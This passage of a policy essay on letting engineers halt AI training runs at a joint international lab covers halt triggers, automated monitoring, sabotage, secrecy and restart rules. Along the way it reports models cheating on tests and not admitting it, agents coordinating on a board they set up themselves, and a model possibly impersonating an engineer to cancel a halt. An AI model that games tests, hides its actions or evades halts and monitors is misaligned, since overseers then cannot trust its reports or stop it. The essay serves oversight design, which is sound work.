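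Critics can reasonably ask what an engineer should look for before halting a training run. A reactor's designers can say what pressure is too high, but nobody can yet set a comparable limit for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies often define their danger thresholds vaguely or do not specify which tests would show that a model had crossed them. Models may also distort the tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined leading models, every one tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it, according to a 2026 report that Perez cites.

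Engineers can base a short halt on specific events, without measuring how dangerous the model is. Even if they disagree about its abilities, they can see whether it has contacted an unapproved address, changed its own scoring software or switched off a monitor. They can also halt a run because they do not understand what it is doing, just as reactor operators may shut down a reactor on their own judgement when no instrument has passed its limit.

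Perez warns that an agent may do harm through many small steps that each look sensible, so no single event stands out. A listed trigger might therefore have to cover a pattern, such as a slow increase in the number of accounts a model can use.

The lack of a measure causes more trouble when the board has to decide whether to restart. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks engineers may not be able to make a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A board might then have to choose between a halt with no clear end and a restart on weak evidence, while several governments ask when their money will produce results.

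Before the investigators report, the board could write down what evidence would justify a restart. This would make it harder to lower the standard once the halt has become expensive, though the board would still have to decide what evidence is enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this practice for safety reviews and compare it to medical trials, where researchers register in advance what will count as success.

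### People cannot watch thousands of agents

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up themselves. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than 190 hours to read them all. Perez notes that people also lose concentration when they watch something that rarely needs them. He cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that the policies relied on people to make checks that people cannot perform.

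Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring. Perez describes an experiment in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of agents' violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. That could be plenty of time for another program to block an action, but four steps could also take only a few seconds, which is too short for a person to respond.

Automatic monitors also raise false alarms. If 1,200 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, it will raise 120 false alarms a day. If each one halted the whole run for an hour, the run would be halted most of the time. The software should usually stop only the flagged agent, and halt the run only if many agents misbehave or the monitoring fails.

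Engineers would then deal with what the software misses, including its own faults. They should be able to halt a run if they can no longer tell what the agents are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and argue that running a system too fast for people to respond to is itself a decision to give up control. They would either forbid this or require two people to approve it in advance. They also suggest giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. This would leave fewer forgotten agents, but it would not prevent an agent from doing damage in its first hour.

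### A halt could serve a saboteur or one government

An employee might halt a run to help a foreign rival, to settle a grudge, or because they oppose the whole project. If one person called a one-hour halt every day, the laboratory would lose $1.75 million a week, or about 4 percent of the weekly cost of its accelerators. This would be a clumsy form of sabotage because the duty officer would know who had called each halt. A saboteur with an engineer's access could do more harm by quietly corrupting the training data.

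The laboratory could still limit repeated halts. If someone wanted to halt the same run again within a week for the same reason, a colleague from another member state would have to agree. New evidence would restore the person's right to act alone. Managers should not be able to take away this right just because an earlier halt proved unnecessary, or staff would soon use it only in disasters.

A government could misuse the authority more effectively than a lone employee could. A member with its own national AI project might want the joint lab to fall behind, and could ask the engineers it has sent there to find reasons to halt runs. It could also press them to keep quiet about a danger if it wanted results quickly.

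Under the model rule, one government's staff could delay a run for about an hour at a time, but could not keep it halted without help from people in other states' delegations. They also could not lift a halt by themselves in the first hour, because the officer and the reviewer must come from different states. For up to 23 hours after that, the head of risk monitoring alone decides whether to restart. The laboratory should therefore choose someone for that post who does not come from the state with the most to gain, and require a written reason for every restart. These measures would not stop several governments from working together to block a restart, which would be a political dispute that a safety rule cannot settle.

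Someone might also fake the command. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A model that could imitate an engineer might likewise try to cancel a halt. The officer needs to confirm who is calling without relying on any system the model can reach, for example by using a separate phone line and a physical key.

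### Rivals would gain from a halt

Even if every false halt lasted an hour, 26 of them a year would delay the laboratory by only about a day. Delay is a much stronger objection to a halt of several months. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single government project could set one standard for pausing, free of competition between companies, but she accepts that fear of foreign adversaries might still lead it to take risks.

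A joint lab would reduce this pressure if it included the states most likely to compete with each other. Its members could agree beforehand that a long halt at the lab would also limit similar work in their national projects. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a comparable arrangement for companies, in which binding stops take effect only after a set number of labs have signed up. Both arrangements work only if members can check that the others have stopped, and neither binds a state or company that stays out.

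The risk of falling behind is a reason to leave long halts to the board, which can weigh that risk against the danger. But it doesn't justify denying engineers the authority to halt a run for the first hour, when they may be the only people who know that something is wrong.

### Secrecy could prevent a fair review

The evidence for a halt may be dangerous to share. If a model has found a way to break into power stations, investigators cannot publish the method, and one member state may not want the others to see it. A government could also classify embarrassing evidence to keep a run going, or claim to have secret evidence in order to keep it halted.

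Rosenbacke and colleagues would let organisations classify the content of a decision record but never its existence. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker and showed whether anyone had challenged the decision, without identifying the challengers. A joint lab could publish a similar summary of each halt, including how long it lasted, who allowed the restart and whether anyone objected.

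The lab would also need a small review panel drawn from several member states, with all its members cleared to see everything. A government that refused to show the panel its evidence could not use that evidence to extend a halt beyond the first day or to justify a restart. Some governments might refuse to join on these terms, particularly if the work involved their weapons or intelligence services. The member states could keep such work out of the joint lab, but then the lab's engineers would have no authority to halt some of the most dangerous projects.
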